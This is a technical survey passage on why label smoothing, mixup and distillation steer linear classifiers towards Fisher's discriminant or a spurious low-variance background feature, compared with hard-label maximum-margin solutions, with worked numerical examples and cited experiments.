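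Other work has extended the result beyond this simple case. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for it to hold in a range of random designs, and *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) compares the support vector machine with least squares. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to kernel methods, which run a linear classifier on a large set of transformed features, such as Fourier features.

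When the condition holds, hard labels, label smoothing and mixup all lead a linear model to the same direction, apart from the effect of unbalanced classes on mixup. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that a practitioner could then skip mixup. This direction can still generalize well. Muthukumar and colleagues showed that good generalization is possible even when every example is a support vector, although classical guarantees for support vector machines depend on having few of them.

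Distillation differs because a linear teacher doesn't usually give all examples the same score. The student keeps the teacher's unequal margins even when all examples are support vectors of the hard-label solution.

### What the loss determines and what gradient descent adds

Soft labels leave much less for gradient descent to choose than hard labels do.

| Targets and data | What the loss determines | What gradient descent from zero adds |
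|---|---|---|
| Full-support, inputs span every dimension | The logit gaps for every possible input | Only that the class weight vectors sum to zero |
| Full-support, fewer examples than dimensions | The logit gaps on the training inputs and their weighted sums | Zero weight in directions that no training input has |
| Sparse, under Thrampoulidis's conditions | The log-odds between classes with positive targets, and that the other classes fall infinitely far behind | The smallest finite part and the maximum-margin direction of the growing part |
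| Hard, separable | That every example ends up on the correct side, infinitely far out | The maximum-margin direction |

In the two-point example, the inputs span both dimensions, so the smoothed loss has a single minimum, and any optimizer that reaches it ends at (2.94, −5.89). The 63-degree difference between label smoothing and hard labels therefore isn't an implicit bias of gradient descent on the smoothed loss. With hard labels, the loss on the same data doesn't determine the direction of the weights. Implicit bias does determine the third coordinate in the distillation example. A student with weights (2, 0, 5) or (2, 0, −100) has the same training loss as (2, 0, 0), and gradient descent ends at (2, 0, 0) because the third weight started at zero.

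When there are more dimensions than examples, different optimizers can reach different minima. Suppose the only training input is (1, 2) and its ideal score is 1. Three optimizers that start from zero all fit this target exactly, but with different weights. Gradient descent moves along the input and ends at (0.2, 0.4). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope and ends at (0, 0.5). An optimizer that changes both weights by the same amount ends at (⅓, ⅓).

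Gunasekar and colleagues found that the solution an optimizer reaches is harder to characterize when the loss has a finite minimum than when it doesn't. Mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by measuring distance with a chosen convex function, reaches the solution closest to the starting point by that measure. For steepest descent in a general norm, the endpoint can depend on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it need not be the solution with the smallest norm. Every early step can affect the endpoint when the minimum is finite, whereas with hard labels the early steps stop mattering as the weights grow.

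### True probabilities against sampled labels

With more examples than dimensions, a linear model usually can't produce the ideal logits for every example, so the minimum is a compromise between examples. Beck and colleagues relate this compromise to the spread of the data within each class. Targets from a linear teacher are an exception, because the teacher's weights match all of them.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this exception in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* to measure how much soft labels help compared with hard ones. In their setup, the true weight vector w* has length 1, and only s of its d entries are nonzero. The inputs x are Gaussian, and the probability of the positive class is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)). A learner receives either these probabilities or hard labels sampled from them.

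If the learner receives the probabilities and n > d, the training loss has its only minimum at w*. The gradient is zero there because every prediction equals its target, and inputs that span all d dimensions make the loss strictly convex, so there is no other minimum. Gradient descent therefore recovers the true weights exactly, including the zeros, without any bias toward sparse solutions.

Hard labels are random, so some examples get the less likely label, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the probability that the data are separable shrinks exponentially with n. When they aren't separable, the loss has a single finite minimum, which isn't w*. They also prove that the excess risk, the extra loss on new data compared with w*, is at least of order (d − 1)/n for every rotation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose predictions don't change when all the training and test inputs are rotated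 together. Gradient descent on a linear model from a zero start is rotation-invariant, even when stopped early. Such an algorithm can't favour weight vectors with many zeros, because a rotation can turn a vector with many zeros into one with none.

Writing each weight as the product of two parameters, w = u × v, avoids the limit. Gradient descent on u and v changes large weights faster than small ones, so the weights that matter grow first, and the others stay near zero if training stops at the right time. Ghosh and colleagues report an excess risk of order s log d/n for this method. Their bound also includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data, about 0.03 in squared distance from w*, so it proves the faster rate only down to that error. In their simulations, with 5 nonzero weights out of 50 and 1,000 training examples, the product form reached a lower validation error than the plain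 linear model when both stopped early.

The two versions of the problem differ only in their labels. When the labels are exact probabilities from a linear source and there are more examples than dimensions, any method that minimizes the loss finds the true weights w*, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters. With sampled labels, the choice of algorithm determines how much of the label noise ends up in the weights. With fewer examples than dimensions, gradient descent finds only the projection of w* onto the span of the inputs, even if the probabilities are exact. If w* has many zeros, this projection usually has none.

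## Why do soft-label classifiers favour directions with little spread within each class?

In a two-class problem, label smoothing sets a common ideal value for the scores, but a linear model with more examples than dimensions can only scatter its scores around that value. Beck and colleagues found that, for Gaussian data, the best compromise is the weight direction in which scores vary least within each class, relative to the distance between the class averages. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936.

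### The cost of overshooting

As in the previous section, flip the sign of the inputs from the negative class, so that a positive score w·x is a correct prediction. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss on an example with score z is

log(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05 z.

The first term is the hard-label loss and the second is the penalty. Their sum is lowest at the ideal score of 2.94.

| Score | Hard-label loss | Smoothed loss |
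|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4.94 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The smoothed loss penalises a score two units above the ideal one, while the hard-label loss at that score is almost zero. Two examples with scores of 0.94 and 4.94 have an average smoothed loss of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for two examples that both score 2.94, although the average score is the same.

Beck and colleagues show that any convex penalty on the logits has this effect if it gives each example's loss a finite minimum. The training loss then averages the same convex function over every example's score, so training clusters the scores around the value that minimises it.

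### Why the best direction is Fisher's

Suppose the flipped inputs are Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ. The score w·x is then Gaussian with mean μ = w·m and variance σ² = wᵀΣw, so the expected loss depends on the weights only through μ and σ.

- **At a fixed mean, more spread never lowers the loss.** If σ is halved, every score moves halfway towards μ. Because the loss is convex, its value at the halfway point is at most the average of the loss at the old score and the loss at μ. The loss at μ is itself no higher than the old expected loss, since a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The new expected loss is therefore no higher than the old one, and the same reasoning works for any amount of shrinking.
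- **The best direction has the smallest ratio σ/μ.** Multiplying w by a constant multiplies μ and σ equally, so the ratio depends only on the direction. Take two directions, A and B, where A has the smaller ratio. Give B the length that minimizes its loss, and then give A the length that produces the same mean score. A now has the same mean with less spread, so its loss is lower.
- **Fisher's direction has the smallest ratio.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w·m)² is at most wᵀΣw times mᵀΣ⁻¹m, with equality only when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹m.

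The argument does not depend on the exact shape of the bowl, so for Gaussian data the smoothing strength and the choice of penalty affect only the length of the weights.

If two independent features both have a mean of 1 after flipping, and their variances are 1 and 0.25, Fisher's direction is (1, 4), which is each feature's mean divided by its variance.

| Direction of the weights | Spread-to-mean ratio | Error on new data |
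|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), first feature only | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| (1, 1), the direction of the mean | 0.56 | 3.7% |
| (0, 1), second feature only | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| (1, 4), Fisher's direction | 0.45 | 1.3% |

Fisher's direction also has the lowest possible error here, because the error of a linear classifier on Gaussian classes depends only on this ratio.

With a quadratic loss, (z − a)², the data don't have to be Gaussian, because the average loss is σ² + (μ − a)² on any dataset. At the best length for a given direction, the remaining loss is a² r²/(1 + r²), where r = σ/μ, so the best direction is again the one with the smallest r. This applies to the training set, using its own mean and covariance, as long as it has more examples than dimensions. The average score then settles at a/(1 + r²), slightly below the target, because shrinking the scores also reduces their spread.

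Strong label smoothing comes close to this case because, as the smoothing strength approaches 1, the ideal score approaches 0, where the logistic loss is almost quadratic. With weak smoothing and few examples, the sample isn't quite Gaussian and the loss isn't quite quadratic, so the direction can depend on the smoothing strength. Beck and colleagues found this in two dimensions. With few examples, the direction drifted at very small penalties and then stabilized, and with more examples it stabilized at much smaller penalties.

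### Hard labels on Gaussian classes

The first step of the proof needs only a convex loss, and the hard-label loss is convex too. Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, proved that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the expected hard-label loss also has a single minimizer, which points in Fisher's direction. The hard-label loss penalizes only low scores, but a Gaussian is symmetric, so a direction with a long upper tail has an equally long lower tail, which the loss does penalize.

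With unlimited Gaussian data, hard and soft labels therefore give the same direction. A preference for small spread within each class distinguishes soft labels from hard ones only when the data are limited or skewed.

Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied limited data, where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in a fixed proportion. They found that for every smooth convex loss with a finite minimum, the trained weights point in Fisher's direction on average. The weights vary around that average from one training set to another, and they vary least with the square loss. The square loss also gives the lowest error when each loss is used with its best amount of weight decay. Mai and Liao note that this advantage depends on the data coming from two clusters. When the inputs form a single cloud and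 the labels follow a logistic model, the square loss is slightly worse than the best choice.

In 1975, Bradley Efron compared logistic regression on hard labels with Fisher's method, for Gaussian classes and many more examples than dimensions. He found that logistic regression is typically between half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to reach the same excess error. In that setting, a smoothed loss can't improve on hard labels by more than about this factor.

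When examples are scarce, even the best of these losses gives a classifier far less accurate than the ideal one. If the ideal classifier has a spread-to-mean ratio of 0.5, its accuracy is 97.7%. In 1,400 dimensions, a standard calculation for large random matrices gives the square-loss solution an accuracy of about 84% with 2,000 examples and about 97% with 14,000. In a real training run, "Fisher's direction" means the one computed from the training sample, which can be a poor estimate of the true one.

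### A clean signal among noisy features

The difference between hard and soft labels is largest when the hard-label data are separable. Beck and colleagues studied this with a model in which only the first input coordinate depends on the class. After the inputs from one class are flipped in sign, this coordinate has the same value for every example, while the other d − 1 coordinates are random noise with mean zero. A classifier that puts all its weight on the first coordinate therefore classifies every example correctly.

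With hard labels, whether gradient descent finds this classifier depends on d/N, the ratio of dimensions to examples. The data are always separable, so gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction. Putting weight on the noise raises the smallest score only if some noise direction has a positive value for every training example. For random noise, a 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that such a direction almost certainly exists when d/N is above 1/2 and almost certainly doesn't when it is below. Above 1/2, the maximum-margin solution therefore uses noise that happens to match the training labels, and it makes mistakes on new data.

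With soft labels, the threshold for N/d moves to 1. If the first coordinate gets the right weight and the noise gets none, every training score equals the ideal score z*, so the loss reaches its minimum. When N is larger than d, no other weights do this, because the N conditions w·x = z* determine all d weights.

| Dimensions per example | Hard labels | Any convex logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 100% test accuracy | 100% |
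| Between 1/2 and 1 | Below 100% | 100% |
| Above 1 | Below 100% | Below 100% |

With 1,400 dimensions, reaching perfect accuracy takes more than 2,800 examples with hard labels and more than 1,400 with smoothed labels. When there are more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors give every example the ideal score. Gradient descent reaches the shortest of these, the equal-margin solution, which puts some weight on noise.

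The sharp threshold depends on the signal having no variation at all, which is unrealistic. In the earlier calculation, where the signal did vary, accuracy at d/N = 0.7 was 84% rather than 100%.

### Late generalisation under weak smoothing

In this model, training reaches the same endpoint for any smoothing strength above zero, but the time it takes depends on the strength. As in the two-point example, weakly smoothed training at first follows the hard-label path, so the weights move towards the maximum-margin direction, which puts some weight on noise. Training accuracy reaches 100% while the model still makes mistakes on new data.

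Once scores approach the ideal value, the penalty shrinks the noise weights towards zero. They shrink slowly because the loss is flat around its minimum, and halving the smoothing strength should roughly double the time this takes.

Beck and colleagues observed this with 2,000 examples in 1,400 dimensions, in runs of up to 200,000 epochs. Without a penalty, the model kept overfitting. With a weak penalty, it overfitted first and reached perfect test accuracy much later, and the delay grew without limit as the penalty went to zero. Researchers call such a delay grokking, a term first used for small neural networks that learned arithmetic-like tasks long after memorizing the training examples. In earlier work on the same model with hard labels, grokking appeared only near d/N = 1/2, but with weak regularization it appears throughout the range from 1/2 to 1. A ten-class version behaved the same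 way. Its test loss rose before it fell, so stopping at the first rise would have kept the worse model.

For hard labels, stopping training early is often the better choice. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies Gaussian classes with at least as many dimensions as examples and some wrong labels. In the paper's simulation, with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and 10% of the labels flipped, the error on new data fell at first and then rose as gradient descent began to fit every label.

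They proved that stopping when the weights are four times as long as Σ⁻¹m makes the excess error shrink at the best possible rate as data is added, if the variances of the input directions fall off quickly. If the variance of the i-th direction falls like 1/i², the excess error shrinks like n^(−2/3) with the number of examples n. If training continues until every label fits, the excess error can shrink no faster than 1/log n when the dimension is about n log n. Ignoring constants, an excess error of 1% takes about 1,000 examples with early stopping and more than 10⁴³ without it. The stopping rule isn't practical as it stands, because it requires knowing the length of the ideal weights.

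Early stopping and label smoothing both keep the weights finite. On separable data, hard-label training passes through the good solution and then moves towards a worse one, whereas training with weak smoothing in Beck and colleagues' model converges to the good solution.

When there are more examples than dimensions, the preference for clustered logits is a property of the smoothed loss, not an implicit bias, as Beck and colleagues call it. The loss has a single minimum that every convergent optimizer reaches, so gradient descent determines only the path and how long it takes. Several of their experiments used Adam, which makes no difference to the endpoint here.

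### Noise outside the signal

In the same model, but with some variation in the signal, Beck and colleagues proved that test accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the noise in the other coordinates when training uses a logit penalty and more examples than dimensions. If the noise doubles, halving its weights keeps every score the same on training and test data. The loss depends only on the scores, so the new minimum has these halved weights.

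The argument fails for hard labels on separable data, because the maximum-margin solution also depends on the length of the weight vector. When the noise coordinates are large, a small weight on them raises the scores a lot, so the shortest separating vector relies on them heavily. At d/N = 0.7, the noise alone can separate the training examples, and the hard-label classifier's accuracy falls towards 50% as the noise grows. At d/N = 0.4, the noise can't separate them without the signal, and the accuracy levels off above 50%.

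The same dependence on length can also favour hard labels. When the noise coordinates are small, using them would take long weights, so the maximum-margin solution makes little use of them. The smoothed solution isn't limited by length in this way, so it uses whatever noise makes the training scores cluster more tightly. Its training scores therefore vary less than the signal does, but its test scores vary more. Beck and colleagues found that the penalty gave better accuracy than hard labels only when the noise exceeded a critical level, which depended on how much the signal varied.

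In the simulations, ordinary weight decay did not have the same effect as a logit penalty. It didn't move the threshold from 1/2 to 1, and accuracy still depended on the noise. For a linear model, the penalty z² is a form of weight decay that penalises each direction according to how much the inputs vary along it, while ordinary weight decay penalises all directions equally. The comparison used one weight-decay strength and runs of 2,000 epochs, against 20,000 for the logit penalty, so it is weaker evidence than the proofs.

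### Heavy tails and image features

Real features are rarely Gaussian. Beck and colleagues tested heavier-tailed noise, drawn from Student-t distributions, with 1,500 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The most extreme distribution had 2.1 degrees of freedom, which gives frequent large outliers and a barely finite variance, but the direction still stayed close to Fisher's. The researchers also constructed a case where this fails, with three points in two dimensions. Adding a loss term that penalizes negative scores changed the direction noticeably but not drastically.

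They then froze a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer features for CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy jumped when they added a small penalty, then stayed nearly constant as they made it stronger, as the theory predicts. They also stretched the part of every feature vector that lies outside the space spanned by the differences between class means. This made the hard-label classifier much worse and harmed the regularized one less.

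This experiment used 512 feature dimensions and 1,000 training images, a ratio of 0.51, which is in the range where the theory predicts that hard labels overfit. On the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, the ratio would be about 0.01, and the penalty's advantage would probably be much smaller.

With more than two classes, the ideal logits for each class are a high value for that class and equal low values for the others. These ideal points are the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes), and training clusters each class around its own corner. Müller and colleagues saw such triangles in networks trained with label smoothing. Beck and colleagues proved the multiclass versions of the noise-free result and of the insensitivity to noise. For general Gaussian classes, they suggest the multiclass form of Fisher's criterion as the natural counterpart but don't prove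 it.

### Mixup and the curse of separability

Mixup also leads to Fisher's direction. Oh and Yun studied two Gaussian classes with means m and −m and covariance Σ/κ, so a larger κ makes the classes tighter. They proved that the expected mixup loss has a single minimum, in the direction Σ⁻¹m. Blending two Gaussian inputs gives another Gaussian, so the argument about spread at a fixed mean still applies.

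Oh and Yun then found that, with hard labels, the number of examples needed for the minimum of the training loss to come close to this direction grows exponentially with κ. Better-separated classes therefore make the best boundary harder to find. Oh and Yun call this the curse of separability.

Examples near the boundary become exponentially rare as κ grows, so the classes may not overlap in the training set. Without overlap, the training set is separable, and gradient descent goes to the maximum-margin direction. That direction is a non-negative combination of the flipped inputs, which all lie in a small ball around m when κ is large. The classifier therefore points roughly along m, when it should point along Σ⁻¹m.

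In the example with two features, this means (1, 1) instead of (1, 4). At κ = 4, the error rate is about 1 in 5,800 for (1, 1) and 1 in 260,000 for (1, 4). Both classifiers are nearly perfect on new data from the same two Gaussians, so the curse concerns the direction of the boundary.

With mixup, a number of examples proportional to κ² is enough. Blends of examples from opposite classes fill the gap between the classes, so there are always training points near the boundary. Their labels also limit the weights, because a large score of either sign gives a high loss on a blend labelled half and half. The ideal weights therefore stay about the same length as κ grows, whereas with hard labels their length grows in proportion to κ.

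Label smoothing should also avoid the curse of separability, although Oh and Yun analysed only hard labels and mixing methods. When the classes are tight, the smoothed scores vary little, so the loss is nearly quadratic over the range they cover. The solution is then close to Fisher's direction for the training sample. Its error depends mainly on d/N, because shrinking both classes by the same factor rescales the sample covariance without changing its shape. Training takes longer, however, because the loss becomes flatter in the directions with little variation. Beck and colleagues saw this in simulations, where runs with very small noise failed to converge in the time allowed.

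Oh and Yun tested their theory in ten dimensions with 500 training examples, repeating each setting 500 times with new data. At κ = 0.5, training with either hard labels or mixup gave the right direction. At κ = 2, the direction was still nearly right with mixup but not with hard labels. In 20 dimensions, all methods needed many more examples.

They also trained a small neural network on two-dimensional data whose best boundary is a sine curve. When the two classes were far apart, the network trained on hard labels drew a nearly straight boundary, while the one trained with mixup drew a slightly distorted version of the curve. The best boundary for CIFAR-10 is unknown, so there they could measure only how far they had to move an image to change the prediction. This distance tended to be larger with mixup than with hard labels.

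In Chidambaram and colleagues' high-dimensional setting, training with mixup leads to the same direction as training with hard labels. The directions differ in Oh and Yun's setting because the data have fewer dimensions than examples and the classes have an uneven covariance.

### Why masking ends at a wrong direction

Oh and Yun modelled CutMix by taking some coordinates from one example and the rest from the other, and mixing the labels as usual. The expected loss again has a single minimum, and the number of examples needed to get close to it doesn't grow with κ. But as κ grows, this minimum approaches a point that depends only on the class means and not on the covariance, so its direction generally differs from Fisher's.

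Suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the classes are very tight. Every mixup blend then lies close to the line through the two means. Changing the weights in the perpendicular direction (1, −1) barely changes the loss, so the small spread within the classes determines that part of the solution and favours Fisher's direction. Masking creates soft-labelled points far from that line, such as (1, −1). These points strongly affect the weights in the perpendicular direction but contain no information about the spread.

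If the masking treats both coordinates alike, then as κ grows the solution in the two-feature example approaches the direction (1, 1), which is 31 degrees from Fisher's direction. In Oh and Yun's simulations, masking did not find the right direction at either κ = 0.5 or κ = 2.

CutMix works well on photographs, so this result doesn't carry over directly. In the linear model, each coordinate has a fixed meaning, while a patch of an image can show any part of an object. Oh and Yun speculate that the distortion may be small on images or even helpful.

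### What a distilled student copies

Distillation gives each example its own target, so it doesn't favour small spread in the same way. If the teacher gives one cat image a score of 2 and another a score of 6, a student that gives both a 4 has a higher loss than one that matches both scores.

Phuong and Lampert prove that a linear student with enough examples copies a linear teacher's weights exactly. The student therefore has Fisher's direction if the teacher does, and the maximum-margin direction if the teacher was trained on separable data with hard labels until its direction converged. Phuong and Lampert define the student's risk as the chance that it disagrees with the teacher, so the risk here is zero even though the student makes all of the teacher's mistakes.

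In Beck and colleagues' model with a perfect signal, a teacher trained on 2,000 hard labels in 1,400 dimensions puts some weight on noise. A linear student trained on this teacher's probabilities copies the noise weights, even if it trains on a million new inputs. Training the student on smoothed versions of the original 2,000 labels instead would remove the noise weights.

A linear student usually can't match a deep teacher exactly. Near the best fit, the distillation loss behaves like a least-squares regression on the teacher's logits that weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one of the two classes. Uncertain examples therefore count most. The student keeps any variation in those logits that a linear function of the inputs can reproduce, so its scores have little spread within each class only if the teacher's scores already cluster.

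## When does that preference lead the model astray?

A feature that varies little within each class is often good to rely on. A stop sign, for example, looks much the same in every photograph while the scenery behind it changes. But if every training photograph of a cow has the same green field behind it, the field may vary less than the cow, and a model that relies on the field will fail on a cow at the beach.

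### A faint, constant background

Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, study data with one feature of each kind. In their two-dimensional example, the class y is +1 or −1. The first feature, which we can think of as the object, is uniformly distributed between y and 10y. The second, the background, is always 0.1y. Both features always have the same sign as y, so either one alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

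With hard labels, gradient descent converges toward the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0.1), which puts 99% of the squared length on the object. With label smoothing of 0.1, the ideal score is 2.94, and the weights (0, 29.4) give every example exactly this score. Any weight on the object would spread the scores, so the smoothed solution ignores the object. Mixup with α = 1 also ignores it, with weights of (0, 35.4).

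Suppose the background changes sign on new data, as if cows and ships had swapped backgrounds. The hard-label classifier still gets every example right, and the other two get every example wrong.

Chidambaram and Ge trained classifiers on 500 points from this distribution. Label smoothing and mixup moved the decision boundary much closer to the background-only solution than weight decay did, but the boundary didn't reach it. Training was short for this problem. The background weight has to reach 29.4, but with a background value of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, 500 plain gradient steps can move it by at most about 0.5.

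### The assumptions and the three results

The general version splits the input coordinates into two groups, which we can still call object and background. The inputs are bounded and have mean zero, and the classifier is linear with two classes.

The result for hard labels assumes that the object separates the classes better, meaning that for every unit-length direction in the background group, some unit-length direction in the object group gives every example a higher score. Chidambaram and Ge proved that, under this assumption, the minimum of the hard-label loss with weight decay has at least half of its squared weight norm on the object. The same is true of the maximum-margin solution.

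The results for label smoothing and mixup require that the background differs between the classes on average, and that the object varies within each class by at least some fixed amount in every direction. They assume nothing about separation. As the variance of the background within each class goes to zero, so does the weight on the object. This holds for any smoothing strength between 0 and 1, and for mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ that blends examples.

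The assumption for hard labels is strong enough to imply linear separability, although Chidambaram and Ge say it doesn't. Applying it to a background direction and then to the opposite direction gives two object directions, and their sum gives every example a positive score. The hard-label result therefore covers only data that the object alone can classify perfectly.

### Why hard labels keep the object

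Chidambaram and Ge argue that if the background had the larger weight, moving some of it to the object at the same total length would raise every score. The conclusion also follows from a property of the maximum-margin solution in the earlier sections, which is a sum of flipped inputs with non-negative weights. The minimum with weight decay has the same form, because there the pull of the data exactly balances the penalty:

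w = (1/β) × average of (1 − p) × flipped input,

where β is the strength of the weight decay and p is the probability the model gives the correct class.

Let u be the direction of the background part of w. By assumption, some object direction v gives every example a higher score than u does. Since w is a positive combination of the examples, v·w is larger than u·w. The background part has length u·w, and the object part has length at least v·w, so the object part is longer.

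Soft labels break this argument, because an example that overshoots its target enters the sum with a negative weight.

### Why soft labels drop it

The smoothed loss curves upwards over the range of scores that training can reach, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average score plus a positive constant times the variance of the scores. Weights on the background alone can bring the average score to its ideal value, and the variance of the resulting scores shrinks to zero as the background's variance does. A weight of length a on the object adds roughly a² times the object's own variance, so a must be small in the best solution when the background varies little.

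The theorem bounds the object weight by a constant times the background's variance, but the proof supports only a bound proportional to the square root of that variance. This slower rate can occur when the object and the background vary together, because a small weight on the object can then cancel the variation in the background. The weight needed is proportional to the background's standard deviation.

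For mixup, the same argument works separately for each pair of classes and each λ. One weight vector can't match the ideal score for every λ, so Chidambaram and Ge instead show that some weights on the background alone minimize the lower bound on the mixup loss.

They also proved a weaker result for any model and any number of classes. The smoothed loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at least a constant times the variance of the model's output probabilities within each class. For mixup, the variance is over blends of the same two classes with the same λ.

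With label smoothing, all examples of a class have the same target q. The loss is the entropy of q plus KL(q‖p), where p is the model's prediction, and training can reduce only the KL term. By Pinsker's inequality, that term is at least half the squared distance between q and p. Because q is fixed within a class, the average squared distance is at least the variance of the predictions, so the average loss exceeds the entropy of the targets by at least half that variance.

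This derivation doesn't require q to be soft, so the bound also holds for hard labels, but it implies different things about the logits in the two cases. With a hard label, logit leads of 10 and 50 both give a probability very close to 1, so the logits can vary enormously while the probabilities barely change. With a smoothed label, the target probability is about 0.9, where differences in the logits still noticeably affect the probability.

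### Planted pixels and coloured digits

To test this on images, Chidambaram and Ge reduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to two classes each and trained logistic regression on the pixels. In every training image, they replaced the first input value, one colour channel of one pixel, with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged. The signal was faint, because the pixels had been scaled to unit variance, and the results were the same with values as small as 0.00001.

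The experiment covered twenty evenly spaced settings of each method, with weight decay from 0 to 0.1, smoothing strength from 0 to 0.75 and mixup α from 0 to 8. Label smoothing and mixup had high test error at every setting, and the learned weights were concentrated on the planted value. Every nonzero weight decay gave a much lower test error.

The second experiment used all ten MNIST digits and a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Each digit class had its own background colour, and the colours were permuted between training and test images, so a model that relied only on the background would fail. As in the first experiment, and over the same ranges of settings, label smoothing and mixup failed throughout, while weight decay worked at every nonzero setting.

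The colours had to be dark, with values of at most 16 out of 255. Chidambaram and Ge note that label smoothing and mixup fail even without this restriction, but weight decay succeeds only with it. Weight decay avoids features that require large weights, which a faint background does and a bright one doesn't. None of these methods distinguishes the object from the background. If the background in the two-feature example were 10 instead of 0.1, the maximum-margin direction would be (1, 10), which relies mostly on the background.

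The experiment separates hard labels from smoothed ones less cleanly than the theory does. Models trained on hard labels without weight decay also had high test error on the planted pixels. Chidambaram and Ge attribute this to training with Adam and to stopping well before the weights could reach the maximum-margin direction. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay helped on these data, but not that smoothing made an unregularized model worse. Both correlations were artificial, so it is hard to say how often real datasets contain a feature this constant and this misleading.

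### Smoothing and weight decay together

Most image recipes use both label smoothing and weight decay, but the theorems compare each used alone. In the experiments, adding a weight decay of 0.0005 to smoothing and mixup changed nothing. However, the smallest nonzero weight decay that Chidambaram and Ge tested on its own was about 0.005, ten times as strong. They don't report results for smoothing combined with a weight decay strong enough to work alone.

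The two-feature example suggests that combining label smoothing with weight decay can matter a lot, because weight decay heavily penalizes a weight of 29.4 on the background. Adding a penalty of 0.00025 times the squared length of the weights, which is a weight decay of 0.0005, moves the minimum of the smoothed loss from (0, 29.4) to about (0.41, 6.2).

| Training loss | Weights (object, background) | Errors if the background changes sign |
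|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, maximum-margin direction | (1, 0.1), length grows forever | 0% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | (0, 29.4) | 100% |
| Label smoothing with weight decay of 0.0005 | (0.41, 6.2) | about 6% |

The background weight is still larger than the object's, but it now adds only 0.62 to each score, while the object adds between 0.41 and 4.1. How well weight decay protects the model depends on how faint the background is and how much the object varies, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

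The theorems also exclude Gaussian data, where mixup and hard labels can reach the same solution, because Gaussian inputs are unbounded.

On ordinary images, the preference for low spread seems to do little harm to accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge trained ResNet-50 on the full CIFAR-100 dataset with a weight decay of 0.0005. Test error was 29.4% with weight decay alone, 28.6% with label smoothing added and 24.9% with mixup added. Across three network sizes and two datasets, label smoothing did worse than weight decay alone in only one of six comparisons, by 0.03 points.

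### When a blend lands on a real example

Mixup can also fail for a reason unrelated to spread. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed an example with three points on a line, where 0 and 2 have label A and 1 has label B.

An equal blend of 0 and 2 is exactly 1, and its label is A because both points are labeled A. The only training inputs near 1 with the label B are the point 1 itself and blends made almost entirely of it.

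If α is very large, every blend is close to a midpoint. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, three land on 1. Two of these combine 0 with 2 and have the label A, and the third combines 1 with itself and has the label B. The best prediction at 1 is therefore two thirds A, although the correct class is B.

Chidambaram and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on these points. The table gives the probability it assigned to class A.

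| Mixup α | At 0 (label A) | At 1 (label B) | At 2 (label A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

As α grows, the probability the network gives to the wrong class at the middle point rises towards two thirds. With α = 1, blends of 0 and 2 are spread evenly between them, so few fall near 1 and the network classifies that point correctly. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed similar datasets on which mixup fails even with α = 1.

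The failure depends on the network being reasonably smooth. Blends of 0 and 2 almost never equal 1 exactly, so a function with an infinitely narrow spike at 1 could fit both the blends and the original label. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that if such discontinuous functions are allowed, the best mixup classifier classifies every training example correctly.

They also gave a condition under which no spike is needed. It holds if no training example lies on the line segment between an example of a different class and any third example. Photographs have thousands of pixel values, and the average of two looks like a double exposure, so it's very unlikely to match a third photograph.

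To check this, they generated one epoch of near-midpoint blends from a fifth of each training set and measured the distance from each blend to the nearest image of a class not in the blend. The smallest distances were 11.4 for MNIST, 17.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.9 for CIFAR-100. A conflict requires a distance too small for the network to change its output in between, and deep networks can change their output steeply. A larger sample would lower these minimums somewhat, but probably not enough to matter.

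The training results were consistent with this. With α = 1,024, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the original training images of all three datasets was at most one percentage point below that of one trained without mixup. Mixup would be less safe on data with few dimensions or many near-duplicates with different labels.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Label smoothing can also make it harder to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In selective classification, a model abstains when its confidence is low, for example so a doctor can look at the image instead. The usual measure of confidence is the largest output probability. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers.

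Abstention depends only on how the model ranks inputs by confidence. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing improves calibration, but lowering the model's confidence on every input can improve calibration without improving the ranking.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network on street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength. Smoothing slightly lowered the error when the models had to answer everything. But as the models were allowed to skip more inputs, the smoothed ones became worse than those trained on hard labels, and more smoothing widened the gap. At a 1% error limit on ImageNet, the smoothed models could answer almost nothing.

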